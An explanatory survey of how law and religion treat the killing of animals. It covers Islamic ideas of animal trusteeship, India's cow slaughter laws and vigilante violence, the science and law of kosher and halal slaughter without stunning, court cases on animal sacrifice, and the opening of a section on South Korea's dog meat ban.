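In verse 2:30 of the Quran, God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on earth, which many modern Muslims translate as "trustee" or "vicegerent". Al-Hafiz Masri, an imam who led the mosque in Woking, England, based his case for animals on this idea. In *Animals in Islam* (1989), he accepted that humans rank above animals and may eat them, but held that trustees who abuse their power lose any claim to superiority. He condemned factory farming and argued that meat is unlawful if people treated the animal cruelly while breeding, transporting or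 slaughtering it.

That last step is controversial. If Masri is right, much of the chicken sold as halal today is forbidden. But Islamic jurists ordinarily judge whether meat is halal by the animal's species and how it was slaughtered, so a farmer may sin by mistreating a chicken without making its meat forbidden. Jewish law similarly separates the question of cruelty from whether meat is kosher.

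Sarra Tlili, a scholar of Arabic at the University of Florida, thinks the idea of trusteeship is too flattering to humans. Her book *Animals in the Qur'an* (2012) argues that the Qur'an presents animals as psychologically complex and values every species more than readers usually admit. *An Excerpt from Animals in the Qur'an*, on LastProphet.info, gives two reasons against ranking beings by species alone. Placing humans above nature can lead people to treat humans as gods, which conflicts with God's oneness, and judging anyone by species conflicts with his justice. Tlili interprets *khalifa* as "successor", someone who lives on the earth after others, so in her reading verse 2:30 doesn't give humans authority over animals.

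Her reading has to account for verses that seem to favour humans, such as Qur'an 17:70, in which God honours the children of Adam and prefers them to many of his creatures. *Towards a contemporary Islamic environmental ethics* accepts that humans have a special honour and that animals exist for human benefit, but it also gives animals sacred value and places God, rather than humans or animals, at the centre of ethics.

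Tlili and Masri could still agree on much in practice. On a God-centred view, a Muslim may eat a sheep because God allows it, whatever the sheep's rank, so the permission applies only on God's terms. Reformers who want those terms to cover how animals are farmed often cite verse 2:168, which tells people to eat what is lawful and *tayyib*, meaning good or wholesome. They argue that a chicken from a crowded shed may be lawful without being wholesome. Halal certifiers mostly check ingredients and slaughter, so a shopper who accepts this argument has to find out separately how the bird lived.

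## Cow protection law and vigilante violence in India

Most Indian states forbid or restrict cow slaughter for people of all religions. In Gujarat, a Muslim butcher can be imprisoned for life for killing a cow, even though Islam permits eating beef. Hindu reverence for the cow is the main reason for these laws, but the politicians and judges who made this Hindu norm binding on everyone mostly gave agricultural reasons for doing so.

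### A religious norm in agricultural terms

The Constituent Assembly, which wrote India's constitution, debated cow slaughter in November 1948. Some Hindu members wanted an enforceable ban. The Assembly settled on Article 48, which directs the state to organise farming "on modern and scientific lines" and to take steps towards "prohibiting the slaughter, of cows and calves and other milch and draught cattle". Milch cattle give milk, and draught cattle pull ploughs and carts. Article 48 is a directive principle, so legislators have a duty to apply it, but courts cannot enforce it.

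The article does not mention religion. People of any faith could accept the farming argument, as they could Jakarta's rabies argument against dog meat. Syed Muhammad Saadulla, a Muslim member from Assam, was not persuaded. He told the Assembly that he would not oppose an openly religious ban, but that many people suspected the economic case was a way to satisfy Hindu feeling indirectly.

The wording also created a problem for cow protectors, because if the purpose was to help farming, a court could ask whether a particular animal was still useful to a farmer.

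### From Quareshi to Mirzapur

Nearly 2,500 Muslim butchers, tanners, cattle dealers and others soon challenged bans in Bihar, Uttar Pradesh and Madhya Pradesh. In *Mohd. Hanif Quareshi & Others vs. The State of Bihar* (1958), they argued before the Supreme Court of India that the laws destroyed their trade, singled out their community and stopped Muslims from sacrificing cows at Eid al-Adha, which Indians call Bakrid.

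The judges rejected the religious argument because nobody had shown that Islam obliges a Muslim to sacrifice a cow rather than some other animal. The argument about trade partly succeeded. The judges upheld a complete ban on killing cows and calves, which Article 48 protects by name. But they allowed states to protect bulls, bullocks (castrated males that do farm work) and female buffaloes only while the animals could still breed, work or give milk. After that, they reasoned, the animals ate scarce fodder that useful cattle needed. Cows that no longer give milk also eat fodder, so farming alone does not explain why the judges let states protect them. The judges accepted that public sentiment could count as only one element in deciding whether a law was reasonable.

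State legislatures spent the next four decades trying to get round this ruling. Bihar raised the minimum slaughter age for bulls, bullocks and female buffaloes to 25, and the court struck that down because experts thought the animals were no longer useful after 15. In 1969, the court rejected a restriction in Madhya Pradesh, holding that a state may not ban a trade merely to respect the sentiments of one section of the people. In 1996, the judges wrote that they were "pained to notice the successive attempts" by Madhya Pradesh to nullify the court's decisions.

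Gujarat managed to ban the killing of bulls and bullocks of any age, which Madhya Pradesh had failed to do. It had banned killing cows in 1961 and bulls and bullocks under 16 years old in 1979, and it removed the age limit in 1994. The state's high court struck down the 1994 change, but the Supreme Court restored it in 2005 by six votes to one. In *State Of Gujarat vs Mirzapur Moti Kureshi Kassab Jamat & Ors*, Chief Justice Lahoti (2005) reviewed the 1958 findings one by one.

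| Finding in 1958 | Lahoti's answer in 2005 |
|---|---|
| Useless cattle eat fodder that useful cattle need | Gujarat has enough fodder, and India could turn wasteland into pasture |
| A ban would seriously disrupt the trade of butchers and hide merchants | Butchers may still kill other animals |
| Many people would lose a staple food or source of protein | Beef is only 1.3% of the meat Indians eat, and they can get protein elsewhere |
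| Shelters leave cattle to die slowly | Shelters have improved, and owners will look after animals that served them |
| Working bulls and bullocks need less protection than cows | They need it most when they are too old to work |

Some of these answers were optimistic. The national report that Lahoti cited on fodder found that existing supplies could meet only about 52% of the needs of India's livestock. To support the claim that owners would keep old cattle, he cited a Gujarat government statement that "farmers love their cattle".

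Lahoti also reinterpreted Article 48. He held that "milch and draught" describes a kind of animal, not its present condition, so a bullock stays protected after it stops working. He called it "reprehensible ingratitude" to send an old animal to slaughter after years of service, and cited a 1976 amendment that makes compassion for living creatures a duty of every citizen. But such compassion would also cover an old buffalo or a goat, and part of his answer to the butchers was that they could go on killing other animals.

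In *State Of Gujarat vs Mirzapur Moti Kureshi Kassab Jamat & Ors*, the lone dissenter, Mathur (2005), found nothing new enough to justify reversing the earlier cases. Bulls and bullocks over 16 years old made up just 1.10% of the animals slaughtered in Gujarat, which the state offered as proof that butchers would lose little. Mathur replied that a ban affecting so few animals could also do little for the public, and did not justify taking away anyone's right to a trade. Both inferences are fair, so the result depends on who has to justify the restriction. The majority presumed that the legislature knew what its people needed.

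The 2005 ruling permits bans without requiring them. According to a case summary by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the Supreme Court confirmed a year later that laws allowing slaughter are not unconstitutional.

### What the states forbid

State laws differ widely. Kerala and several north-eastern states allow cattle slaughter, while Gujarat has some of the harshest penalties for it in the country. Tamil Nadu's law is stricter than Kerala's but more lenient than Gujarat's.

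| | Gujarat | Tamil Nadu |
|---|---|---|
| Slaughter | Illegal for cows, calves, bulls and bullocks of any age | Legal with a certificate for cows over 10 that are unfit for work and breeding |
| Prison term | Ten years to life for killing a cow | Up to three years |
| Burden of proof | A person who transports cattle without a permit must prove that they were not going to slaughter | The prosecution must prove the offence |

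On October 26, 2026, a judge at Kalol in Gujarat sentenced three Muslim men to life in prison for cow slaughter. Police had raided a village house in 2024 and reported finding 277 kg of beef, worth ₹55,400 (less than $600), along with knives, an axe and a weighing scale. The judge wrote that cows would become extinct if courts did not punish such people, according to Chatterjee's *Cows could go extinct if killers not punished*. The judge also quoted the Rig Veda and the Laws of Manu, both of which contain passages that accept meat-eating. Gujarat's deputy chief minister praised the verdict as a clear message that the law would never spare those who slaughter cows, according to Hindustan Times' *Gujarat court sentences 3 to life for cow slaughter, cites Manusmriti* (2026).

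Pressure for stricter rules continues elsewhere. On May 27, 2026, the day before Bakrid, the Madras High Court ordered Tamil Nadu to ensure that nobody slaughtered a cow or calf on Bakrid "or any other day". The state appealed, arguing that its own 1958 law permits some slaughter, and the Supreme Court suspended the order in July (The Pioneer, *SC stays Madras HC order on cow slaughter*, 2026). On December 4, at a rally that was part of a campaign for a nationwide ban, the chief minister of Madhya Pradesh said his government was considering life imprisonment for cow slaughter and, if necessary, the death penalty (IANS, *'Will not allow cow slaughter'*, 2026).

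### Vigilantes and police

Groups of self-appointed cow protectors, or *gau rakshaks*, patrol roads, stop trucks and seize cattle. Some beat or kill the people they catch. Human Rights Watch (2019), in *Violent Cow Protection in India*, counted at least 44 people killed in such attacks between May 2015 and December 2018, 36 of them Muslims. About 280 more were injured in over 100 incidents. The organisation blamed anti-Muslim rhetoric by members of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that has governed India since 2014, and found that police often stalled prosecutions. According to JURIST's *Rights group calls for greater protection against India cow protection vigilante groups* (2019), the authorities charged members of the victim's family under the cow slaughter laws in a third of the cases.

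The count is probably too low because, as ThePrint points out, official crime statistics do not record these attacks separately. The count alone also cannot show that violence rose under the BJP. Bloomberg News' *Cow Vigilantes in India Killed at Least 44 People, Report Finds* (2019) notes that Human Rights Watch gave no figures for a comparable earlier period.

In July 2018, in a case brought by the activist Tehseen Poonawalla, the Supreme Court ordered every state to appoint a senior police officer in each district to prevent lynching. It also told states to compensate victims and to try cases within six months if possible. The court asked Parliament to create a separate offence of lynching. India's new criminal code, in force since 2024, has a specific provision for murder by a group of five or more people acting on grounds such as caste, community or personal belief.

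Courts do convict some attackers, though slowly. In June 2026, a court in Madhya Pradesh gave seven men life sentences for a 2022 lynching over suspected cow smuggling (Pahwa, *'Extreme Brutality'*, 2026). *After convicting a lynch mob, a judge becomes communal campaign's target* (Kumar, 2026) describes what appears to be the same case but puts the number of men at 14. The victim was a truck driver, Sheikh Lala Nazir Ahmed, and the judge, Tabassum Khan, later became the target of a religious hate campaign. In July 2026, a Muslim cattle trader was found dead in Cooch Behar, West Bengal, and his family accused cow vigilantes of killing him (The Siasat Daily, *Bengal cattle herder's body found, family blames cow vigilantes*, 2026).

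Police have shot far more alleged cow smugglers than vigilantes are known to have killed. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in Washington, collected records of nearly 650 alleged smugglers, most of them Muslims, whom police in Uttar Pradesh had shot and injured since 2020. Reporters reviewed more than 200 of these cases for the Associated Press article *In India, police shootings of alleged cow smugglers raise alarm about impunity* (2026). In many of them, police had shot the person in the leg, usually below the knee. Local people call this tactic "Operation Langda" ("Operation Lame").

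A senior officer told the Associated Press that police shoot only in self-defence and have no order to aim at legs. He added that police in his state shoot fewer suspects per person than American police do, but that comparison doesn't show whether these shootings were justified. Officers under fire in the dark seem unlikely to hit the same part of the body so consistently. However, the records cover only shootings that police chose to publicise, so these shootings may not be typical. State data on killings show a religious imbalance too. Between March 2017 and October 2026, police in Uttar Pradesh killed 316 people suspected of all kinds of crime in such encounters. Of these, 110 (35%) were Muslim, compared with about 20% of the state's population.

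### The case for the laws and against them

Defenders of the laws can say that seeing or hearing of a cow's slaughter deeply hurts many Hindus, while a Muslim who gives up beef can still eat goat and sacrifice one at Bakrid. Most societies put some of the majority's taboos about animals into law. But Law and Other Things, an Indian legal blog, argues that the constitution allows restrictions on a trade only in "the interests of the general public", and that one community's religious preference does not qualify, however deeply held. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1969. Even in 2005, the majority relied on compassion and economics rather than Hindu belief, so the Kalol judgment's use of scripture is hard to reconcile with the legal basis of the ban.

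The economic case has weakened since 1958, as tractors, chemical fertiliser and bottled gas have replaced much of what bullocks and their dung provided. Gujarat argued in 2005 that half its farms were too small for tractors. It also tested 156 bullocks over 16 years old and found that they averaged 0.68 horsepower, compared with 0.83 for a bullock in its prime, and that 93% could still do light or medium work. But farmers will keep a useful bullock without any law, so the ban matters only for animals whose owners would rather sell them.

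The laws mainly hurt butchers and leather workers, many of them Muslims or Dalits, poor people who relied on beef as cheap meat, and farmers who can no longer sell old cattle. They also protect cows far more than other animals. In 1958, Uttar Pradesh defended leaving buffaloes out of its ban for reasons unrelated to what buffaloes can feel: females gave too much milk to be in danger of slaughter, and males were not much use for work. Penalties are also uneven. Under India's general law against cruelty to animals, a first conviction for beating or starving an animal, even a cow, has long carried a fine of no more than 50 rupees.

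### Do the laws reduce harm to cattle?

India is the world's largest milk producer, and the slaughter laws make it hard for dairy farmers to dispose of male calves and dry cows. Suppose, hypothetically, that a cow permanently stops giving milk at 10, lives to 16 and costs ₹60 a day to feed. Her owner would spend about ₹131,000 feeding an animal that earns almost nothing. Without a ban, he could sell her and put the money towards a younger cow.

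Many owners turn such animals loose. The 2019 livestock census counted about 5 million stray cattle. They cause road accidents and raid crops, so farmers stay up at night to guard their fields. Choudhury observes in *Holy cow, unholy sentence* that Gujarat has handed down life sentences to save cows from extinction, while its high court judges criticise city authorities because there are too many cattle on the roads. He describes full shelters, cattle that die from eating plastic, and starvation in run-down, state-funded shelters. These individual reports do not show how common starvation is, but they match what the judges predicted in 1958.

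Male cattle provide stronger evidence. The 2019 census found about 145 million female cattle and only 47 million males, although roughly equal numbers are born. Some of the missing males were slaughtered legally in states that allow it, and others were slaughtered illegally or taken to Bangladesh. Many calves die young because farmers underfeed them to save milk. The census figures don't distinguish these causes, and tractors would have made bullocks unwanted even without a ban. Still, if the laws kept most male cattle alive, the gap would be much smaller.

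The bans may also shift killing onto buffaloes. Most states allow the slaughter of at least some buffaloes, and India exports more than a million tonnes of buffalo meat a year, making it one of the world's largest exporters of bovine meat. Old buffaloes therefore keep some resale value, which gives dairy farmers a reason to replace protected cows with buffaloes that will probably be slaughtered.

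Some cattle clearly benefit from slaughter bans, such as an old cow whose owner feeds her until she dies. Others slowly starve instead of being killed quickly, or are taken on long illegal journeys in crowded trucks and slaughtered without inspection. Good before-and-after studies of cattle welfare are lacking, so nobody knows how many animals are in each group. A Jain who thinks killing is wrong in itself could support the bans even if most cattle suffered more as a result. Someone who cares mainly about welfare would want the state to pay for decent shelters before closing slaughterhouses, and to reduce the number of unwanted calves. Indian governments already subsidise sex-sorted semen, which makes about nine calves in ten female. This reduces the number of unwanted bulls, but the cows will still need care when they are old.

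## Religious slaughter and animal sacrifice in the courts

India's cow laws stop Muslims from killing an animal that the Hindu majority reveres. In Europe and the Americas, people who object to slaughter by Jews, Muslims and followers of African-derived religions usually eat the same species themselves, but object to how or why these minorities kill the animals.

### How kosher and halal slaughter work

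In shechita, the Jewish method, a trained slaughterer called a *shochet* draws a very sharp knife across the animal's throat. The knife is about twice as long as the neck is wide, so the shochet can cut without pressing. The stroke severs the windpipe, the gullet, the carotid arteries that supply the brain and the jugular veins that drain it. If the shochet pauses, presses down or uses a nicked blade, observant Jews may not eat the meat. Inspectors check the animal's health beforehand and its organs afterwards. Meat that fails any of these checks goes to the general public as ordinary meat, according to Faunalytics' *When Kosher Slaughter Fails To Meet Its Own Standards*.

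In dhabihah, the Islamic method, the slaughterer says God's name over a healthy, living animal, cuts its throat and lets the blood drain. *Pros and cons of different stunning methods from a Halal perspective* describes a cut through the same vessels as in shechita.

Jewish law requires the animal to be free of serious injury, or "blemish" (Wood, 2026, *Food Standards Agency says ‘no clear evidence’ non-stun slaughter is worse*), at the moment of the cut. This rules out any stun that damages the brain. All kosher meat therefore comes from unstunned animals, according to *Food Fact Check* (2026) from the Food Standards Agency, which inspects slaughterhouses in England and Wales.

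Islamic law mainly requires the animal to be alive when it is cut. The Qur'an forbids carrion, including animals that died from a blow, so a stun that kills makes the meat unlawful. An animal given a reversible stun, usually an electric current through the head, would recover if it were not cut. The official halal authorities of Malaysia and Indonesia and Britain's Halal Food Authority accept reversible stunning under certain conditions, but Britain's Halal Monitoring Committee does not. The committee told Rimi (2026, *No clear evidence non-stun slaughter causes more welfare breaches, FSA finds*) that some scholars think stunning causes suffering and makes an animal more likely to die before the cut.

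Lord Trees, a vet, told the House of Lords that New Zealand stuns all its sheep and their meat still qualifies as halal (Parallel Parliament, 2026). British meat processors hope a new halal mark for pre-stunned sheep meat will win them similar export markets, according to FarmingUK's *Pre-stun halal scheme aims to strengthen UK sheep meat trade* (2026).

Most halal meat in Britain comes from stunned animals. According to the Food Standards Agency, 88% of halal meat chickens in England and Wales are stunned. Sheep are the main exception. In 2024, slaughterhouses in England and Wales killed 29% of all sheep without stunning, compared with 3% of poultry and 2% of cattle. The figure for sheep was 23% in 2022.

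### How long animals stay conscious

An unstunned animal may feel pain until blood loss makes it unconscious. Researchers estimate when it loses consciousness mainly by measuring electrical activity in its brain. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU, compiled their results in *Welfare of sheep and goats at slaughter* and *Welfare of cattle at slaughter*. The table combines some of these results with two figures from the halal review.

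| Animals | Sign of unconsciousness | Seconds after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep, arteries and veins cut on both sides | Brain and behavioural responses | 14 |
| Sheep, one artery and one vein cut | Brain and behavioural responses | 70 |
| Sheep in another study | Change in brain waves | 15 on average |
| Lambs whose heads nobody held | Change in brain activity | 52 on average (22 to 82) |
| Calves aged 4 to 8 weeks | Change in brain waves | 10 |
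| Calves aged 1 week | Brain waves too weak for sensation | 65 to 85 in seven calves, 34 in one |
| Cows killed by shechita | Start of large, slow brain waves | 7.5 on average (5 to 13) |
| The same cows | No brain response to light | 55 on average (20 to 102) |

Technique explains much of the variation in sheep. Cutting only one side of the neck leaves the brain with a blood supply. Researchers thought that the lambs' unsupported heads had closed the wound and slowed the bleeding.

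For cattle, the answer also depends on what counts as unconsciousness. The cows killed by shechita could have lost consciousness after 7.5 seconds or after 55 seconds. The 55-second figure is probably too high, because an anaesthetised brain can still respond to light, but the 7.5-second figure may be too low.

Hascalovici, Schipper and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid loss of consciousness in cattle following nonstun slaughter*, reviewed 15 studies and concluded, relying on the four they rated highest, that cattle lose consciousness within 10 seconds. Their conclusion applies to correct cuts in calm, ideal conditions, which busy slaughterhouses won't always provide.

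Critics of unstunned slaughter have long suspected that the vertebral arteries, which the knife does not reach, keep cattle conscious for longer. Hascalovici, Pozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Vertebral Artery Contribution to Cerebral Cortex Perfusion in Cattle After Slaughter*, reviewed 13 studies and found that flow through these arteries drops to negligible levels. The finding undermines this explanation, but some animals still took a long time to lose consciousness.

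The cut may hurt. The Forward's *Maximizing animal welfare in kosher slaughter* describes a New Zealand study in which calves' brain waves indicated pain. It objects that the researchers used a machine-sharpened knife that may have been too short, and that nobody had repeated the experiment with a kosher knife. Cattle also keep breathing after the cut and can inhale blood. In a study of halal slaughter cited by *Stunning Compliance in Halal Slaughter*, 58% of the animals had blood lining the windpipe. Experts disagree about whether animals feel this blood, since the knife also severs the nerves that would carry the signal.

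Stunning can also fail. *Indicators used in livestock to assess unconsciousness after stunning* cites a study of more than 37,000 pigs and cattle in which an average of 3% to 14%, depending on the method, showed signs of insufficient stunning. An animal given a reversible stun may also wake up before it dies. *A Comparison of the Methods of the Pre-Slaughter Stunning of Cattle* reports that a head-only electrical stun lasts 34 seconds in calves, while death from bleeding can take 55 seconds. The halal review therefore recommends cutting a calf's throat within 12 seconds of the stun.

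A rough calculation shows how badly stunning would have to fail to be worse than no stunning. Suppose every unstunned cow stays conscious for 10 seconds, as in the most favourable review, and stunning fails for 14% of cows. Stunning would then cause more suffering overall only if each failure made a cow suffer for more than about 71 seconds (10 ÷ 0.14). If 3% of stuns failed, the figure would be 333 seconds. The calculation assumes that every second is equally painful and that a successful stun is painless. The second assumption is fair for a bolt gun but not for the carbon dioxide used on pigs. The philosopher Birch (2026) writes in *The ethical quandary of non-stun animal slaughter* that these pigs slowly asphyxiate over about a minute. For cattle and sheep, the evidence favours stunning, though by less than it would if stunning always worked.

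### What British inspectors found

In August 2026, British newspapers reported that the Food Standards Agency had found "no clear evidence" that slaughter without stunning was worse for animals. The phrase comes from *Animal Welfare Report 2024/25*, a paper that Wynn-Davies and Maher (2025) wrote for the agency's board almost a year earlier. They reported no clear evidence that "animal welfare breaches are more or less likely" without stunning than with it.

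A breach here means a violation of welfare law. Inspectors recorded 509 breaches in slaughterhouses that year, affecting 33,920 of more than a billion animals. Leaving pens without water or botching a stun can be a breach. But cutting the throat of a conscious cow under the religious exemption is legal, so it is not a breach even if the cow stays conscious for a minute. Baroness Hayman, a minister, told the House of Lords that some slaughterhouses kill animals both with and without stunning, and that audit results are difficult to link to either method, according to Parallel Parliament.

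Wood reported that the campaign group Shechita UK welcomed the finding and asked the government to drop its stated preference for stunning. The group argues that the kosher cut is itself a stun because it causes rapid and irreversible loss of consciousness. This argument would be strong if every cow lost consciousness within a few seconds.

The Food Standards Agency does not treat slaughter with and without stunning as equal. Its *Food Fact Check* describes stunning as effective at preventing pain. Its *Annual Animal Welfare Report 2025/26* (2026), published two months before the newspaper stories, does not repeat the sentence about breaches. In that report, the agency asks the board to support efforts to reduce slaughter without stunning.

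Veterinary bodies take a firmer position. EFSA says animals should always be stunned before the cut, and the Federation of Veterinarians of Europe calls slaughter without stunning unacceptable under any circumstances. In a statement carried by International Animal Health, the British Veterinary Association calls for Britain to ban the practice. These opinions concern what an animal feels during and after the cut, so a count of legal breaches does not contradict them.

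### European law from the exemption to Strasbourg

EU Regulation 1099/2009 requires slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them. Article 4(4) exempts religious slaughter, and Article 26 allows member states to adopt stricter rules. Flanders and Wallonia, two of Belgium's three regions, used this power in 2017 and 2018 to repeal their religious exemptions. Both still permit religious slaughter if the stun is reversible and does not kill the animal.

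Jewish and Muslim groups challenged the bans in Belgium's Constitutional Court, which referred questions about the Flemish one to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In December 2020, the EU Court ruled against them, contrary to the advice of its own advocate general. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* (2024) quotes the main steps of its reasoning:

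1. The ban limits religious freedom, because it conflicts with the beliefs of some Jews and Muslims.
2. It leaves the essence of that freedom intact, because it changes one part of the rite and does not forbid the rite itself.
3. It pursues a legitimate aim, because the EU recognises animal welfare as a general interest (Article 13 of its treaty covers it).
4. It is necessary, because scientists agree that prior stunning is the best way to reduce suffering, and because member states have wide discretion on questions where they disagree.
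5. It is proportionate, because the stun is reversible, values change over time and believers can still buy meat from elsewhere.

The second step is weak as applied to Jews. Judges may see stunning as a small change to the rite, but if it makes the meat unfit for an observant Jew to eat, the slaughter has lost its whole purpose for that person.

The Constitutional Court upheld both bans in 2021, and the challengers went to the European Court of Human Rights. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state restrict religious practice only for listed aims, such as public safety, health, morals and the rights of others. Animal welfare is not listed, but in February 2024 the judges decided for the first time that a state could protect it as part of "public morals". They reasoned that morality changes over time and is not only about how people treat one another. They also gave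 weight to the long debates in both regional parliaments and to earlier reviews by two courts. They found no violation of religious freedom and no discrimination.

The barrister Graham Zellick thinks this reasoning endangers minorities. According to New Law Journal's *NLJ this week* (2025), he argues that the judges weakened the requirement that restrictions be necessary and failed to protect religious freedom from the majority. He also criticises the court for refusing to send the case to its Grand Chamber, which rehears the most important cases.

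Zellick's concern about "public morals" is serious, because Article 9 exists partly to protect unpopular religions from the majority's moral views. If widespread disapproval is enough to create a public moral, almost any unpopular rite is at risk. The Belgian bans have a stronger basis than disapproval alone, because there is evidence that the animals suffer. The judges relied on that evidence in deciding that the bans were necessary. They could have answered much of Zellick's objection by also requiring evidence of harm before accepting a moral view as a legitimate aim.

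In *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium*, Verniers (2024) defends the judgment but thinks the law treats animals inconsistently. She argues that farmed fish also have welfare needs, yet the law gives them less protection than farmed land animals.

### Brussels and the British labelling dispute

Brussels is the only Belgian region that still allows slaughter without stunning. A proposed ban failed in a parliamentary committee in 2022. *GAIA protests against slaughter without stunning in Brussels* (Apelblat, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the animal welfare group GAIA put up billboards accusing politicians from two parties, MR and Les Engagés, of blocking further debate. Opponents of a ban cite religious freedom or fear losing votes. The region's only slaughterhouse kills up to 30,000 animals a year without stunning and is due to close in 2027, so the practice may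 end there without a vote.

Britain has allowed religious slaughter without stunning since it first made stunning compulsory, in Scotland in 1928 and England in 1933. The current dispute is about labels. Nearly 116,000 people have signed a petition for sellers, including restaurants, to state whether meat comes from stunned animals (Harpin, 2026, *Shechita UK hits out at Westminster petition debate on meat labelling*). MPs scheduled a debate on it for December 7, 2026, which Shechita UK called "yet another attempt to undermine Jewish life". The Conservative MP Esther McVey has also introduced a bill to require labels on kosher and halal meat, with a second reading due on January 15, 2027 (Sinclair, 2026, *Esther McVey revives kosher meat labelling bill despite concerns*).

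The two proposals would give shoppers different information. Since most halal meat comes from stunned animals, a halal label would not help someone who wants to avoid unstunned meat. The label proposed in the petition would help, but it would put gassed pigs in the same category as cattle shot with a bolt gun. Labels that named the method would be more informative, and they would avoid Shechita UK's main complaint about McVey's bill, that it singles out religious slaughter.

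Birch supports compulsory labels and a ban on exporting unstunned meat. He argues that Britain makes an exception to its stunning rule to preserve religious harmony at home, and that exports do nothing for this. He estimates that slaughterhouses kill about 3 million sheep a year without stunning, and he thinks Britain's 4 million Muslims and 270,000 Jews could not plausibly eat them all. The numbers alone don't prove this, since they come to about 0.7 sheep per person a year, or perhaps 14 kg of meat, which is a lot but possible for people who eat no pork. However, many British Muslims accept stunned meat, so a good part of the 3 million probably does go to exports or to customers who didn't ask for unstunned meat.

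Birch also holds that labels would not limit religious freedom at all. But kosher butchers depend on selling rejected carcasses to the general public, and if labels put those customers off, kosher meat would become more expensive. The higher price would burden a small community, though much less than a ban would. It would rise only because other shoppers would refuse the meat if they knew how the animal died.

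### Animal sacrifice

In a sacrifice, people kill an animal as an offering to a god, spirit or ancestor. They often eat it afterwards, but food is not the main purpose, so critics may see the killing as unnecessary, unlike slaughter for food.

The leading American case concerns Santería, a religion that enslaved West Africans and their descendants developed in Cuba. Its followers sacrifice chickens, goats and other animals to spirits called orishas, and usually cook and eat the meat. In 1987, the Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye announced plans to open in Hialeah, Florida, and the city council responded by banning ritual animal sacrifice.

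The US Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that a law may burden religion without special justification if it is neutral and applies generally. In *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. Hialeah* (1993), all nine justices agreed that Hialeah's rules failed this test. Justice Anthony Kennedy pointed out that people could still hunt, fish, exterminate pests and slaughter animals by the kosher method. The rules prohibited little except Santería sacrifice. If the council was worried about cruel methods or rotting carcasses, it could have regulated these for everyone. Justice Harry Blackmun noted that a general law against cruelty would have raised a harder question, which the court did not have to answer.

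Brazil's Supreme Federal Court decided almost the opposite case in March 2019. The southern state of Rio Grande do Sul had exempted the rites of Afro-Brazilian religions such as Candomblé from its animal protection code, and prosecutors argued that this favoured some religions over others. The judges unanimously upheld the exemption, although some wanted it to cover every religion. Several reasoned that these religions have faced particular prejudice, so naming them in the law makes their protection more equal. Defenders of the rites also argued that the state should not forbid a priest to kill a chicken while it allows slaughterhouses to kill millions.

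That comparison works best for a quick killing. In 2009, a South African court considered a slower one. At *Ukweshwama*, the Zulu first-fruits festival, young men kill a bull with their bare hands, and tradition holds that its strength passes to the king. Animal Rights Africa, a campaign group, asked the High Court in Pietermaritzburg to stop the killing. It claimed that the men take around 40 minutes and tear at the bull's tongue and eyes. A Zulu historian testified that they break its neck and that it dies within minutes. The judge preferred the historian's account and refused to ban the killing. Much depended on how the bull dies, which a vet at the ceremony could have helped to settle. If the campaigners were right, the killing was far crueller than kosher or halal slaughter.

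The Gadhimai festival, held every five years in southern Nepal, raises the same questions on a much larger scale. Hindu worshippers, many of them from India, sacrifice buffaloes, goats and birds to thank the goddess Gadhimai or ask for her help. Estimates of the number of animals killed in 2009 run to several hundred thousand. Before the 2014 festival, India's Supreme Court ordered the Indian government to stop people taking animals illegally into Nepal. The order relied on export rules, so the judges did not have to decide whether worshippers had a right to sacrifice. In 2015, campaigners announced that the temple had agreed to end the killing, but its officials later denied having banned it. Nepal's Supreme Court refused to order an immediate stop and told the government to phase out sacrifice gradually. By campaigners' estimates, worshippers killed more than 4,000 buffaloes at the 2024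 festival, compared with perhaps 20,000 in 2009. This drop suggests that border checks and persuasion reduced the killing.

### Two legal tests applied to the Flemish ban

American courts ask whether a law singles out a religion, while European courts ask whether the law's burden on believers is proportionate to its benefits. The ruling on a law like the Flemish ban on slaughter without stunning can depend heavily on which test a court applies.

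The Flemish ban requires every slaughterhouse to stun animals, so its wording does not single anyone out, whereas Hialeah left almost every kind of killing except sacrifice legal. But other Flemish slaughterhouses already had to stun animals, so repealing the exemption changed the law only for Jews and Muslims. Hunters and anglers may also still kill conscious animals. The EU Court answered that nobody can stun a deer before hunting it, so requiring this would make the idea of hunting meaningless. This explains why hunters cannot follow the rule, but Jews cannot follow it either, and the Court's answer does not explain why Flanders should excuse hunters and not Jews.

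The ban would probably have passed the American test as it stood in 1993. Since *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), however, a state that treats any comparable secular activity better than religion must show that it has a compelling reason and no milder option. Activities are comparable if they pose a similar risk to the interest the state is protecting. A deer wounded by a hunter can suffer for longer than a cow with a cut throat, so a challenger would have a good argument that hunting is comparable.

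Under the European test, the Flemish ban on slaughter without prior stunning clearly has a legitimate aim, but its necessity is more doubtful. Austria requires slaughterers to stun an animal immediately after a religious cut. This shortens any suffering to a few seconds, and some rabbis tolerate it because the ritual act is already complete. The Flemish parliament could argue that only prior stunning prevents the pain of the cut itself. A judge has to decide whether sparing animals those few seconds justifies a much greater burden on believers. The European Court of Human Rights largely left that decision to the parliament.

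Imports make it even harder to balance animal welfare against religious freedom. The EU Court counted in the ban's favour the fact that Flemish Jews and Muslims can buy meat from unstunned animals abroad. But if they buy as much as before, just as many animals die without stunning in another country. The ban helps animals only to the extent that it burdens believers, by leading them to eat less meat or accept stunning. An import ban would do more for animals, but it would leave observant Jews in Flanders with no fresh meat they could eat, and EU law does not let Flanders block such meat from other member states.

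## Dog meat in South Korea and China

People in South Korea and China disagree about whether dogs are food, whereas most people on both sides of court cases about religious slaughter accept that cattle, sheep and chickens are. Most South Koreans have decided that dogs are not food, and from February 7, 2027, anyone who kills a dog for meat there could face up to three years in prison.

### How Koreans stopped eating dogs

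Koreans have eaten dog for centuries, though for most it was never an everyday food. Many older people believe that *boshintang*, a dog meat stew, restores strength on the three hottest days of summer. Dog meat became more common after the Korean War, when food was scarce, according to *Ending the Dog Meat Industry in South Korea* (2025), a history by Humane World for Animals, which campaigned for the ban. Sung's *Legal Study on Dog Meat Ban Act and Its Challenges* (2024) reports that 40 years ago Koreans kept dogs much as they kept pigs, often tied up in the yard and without names.

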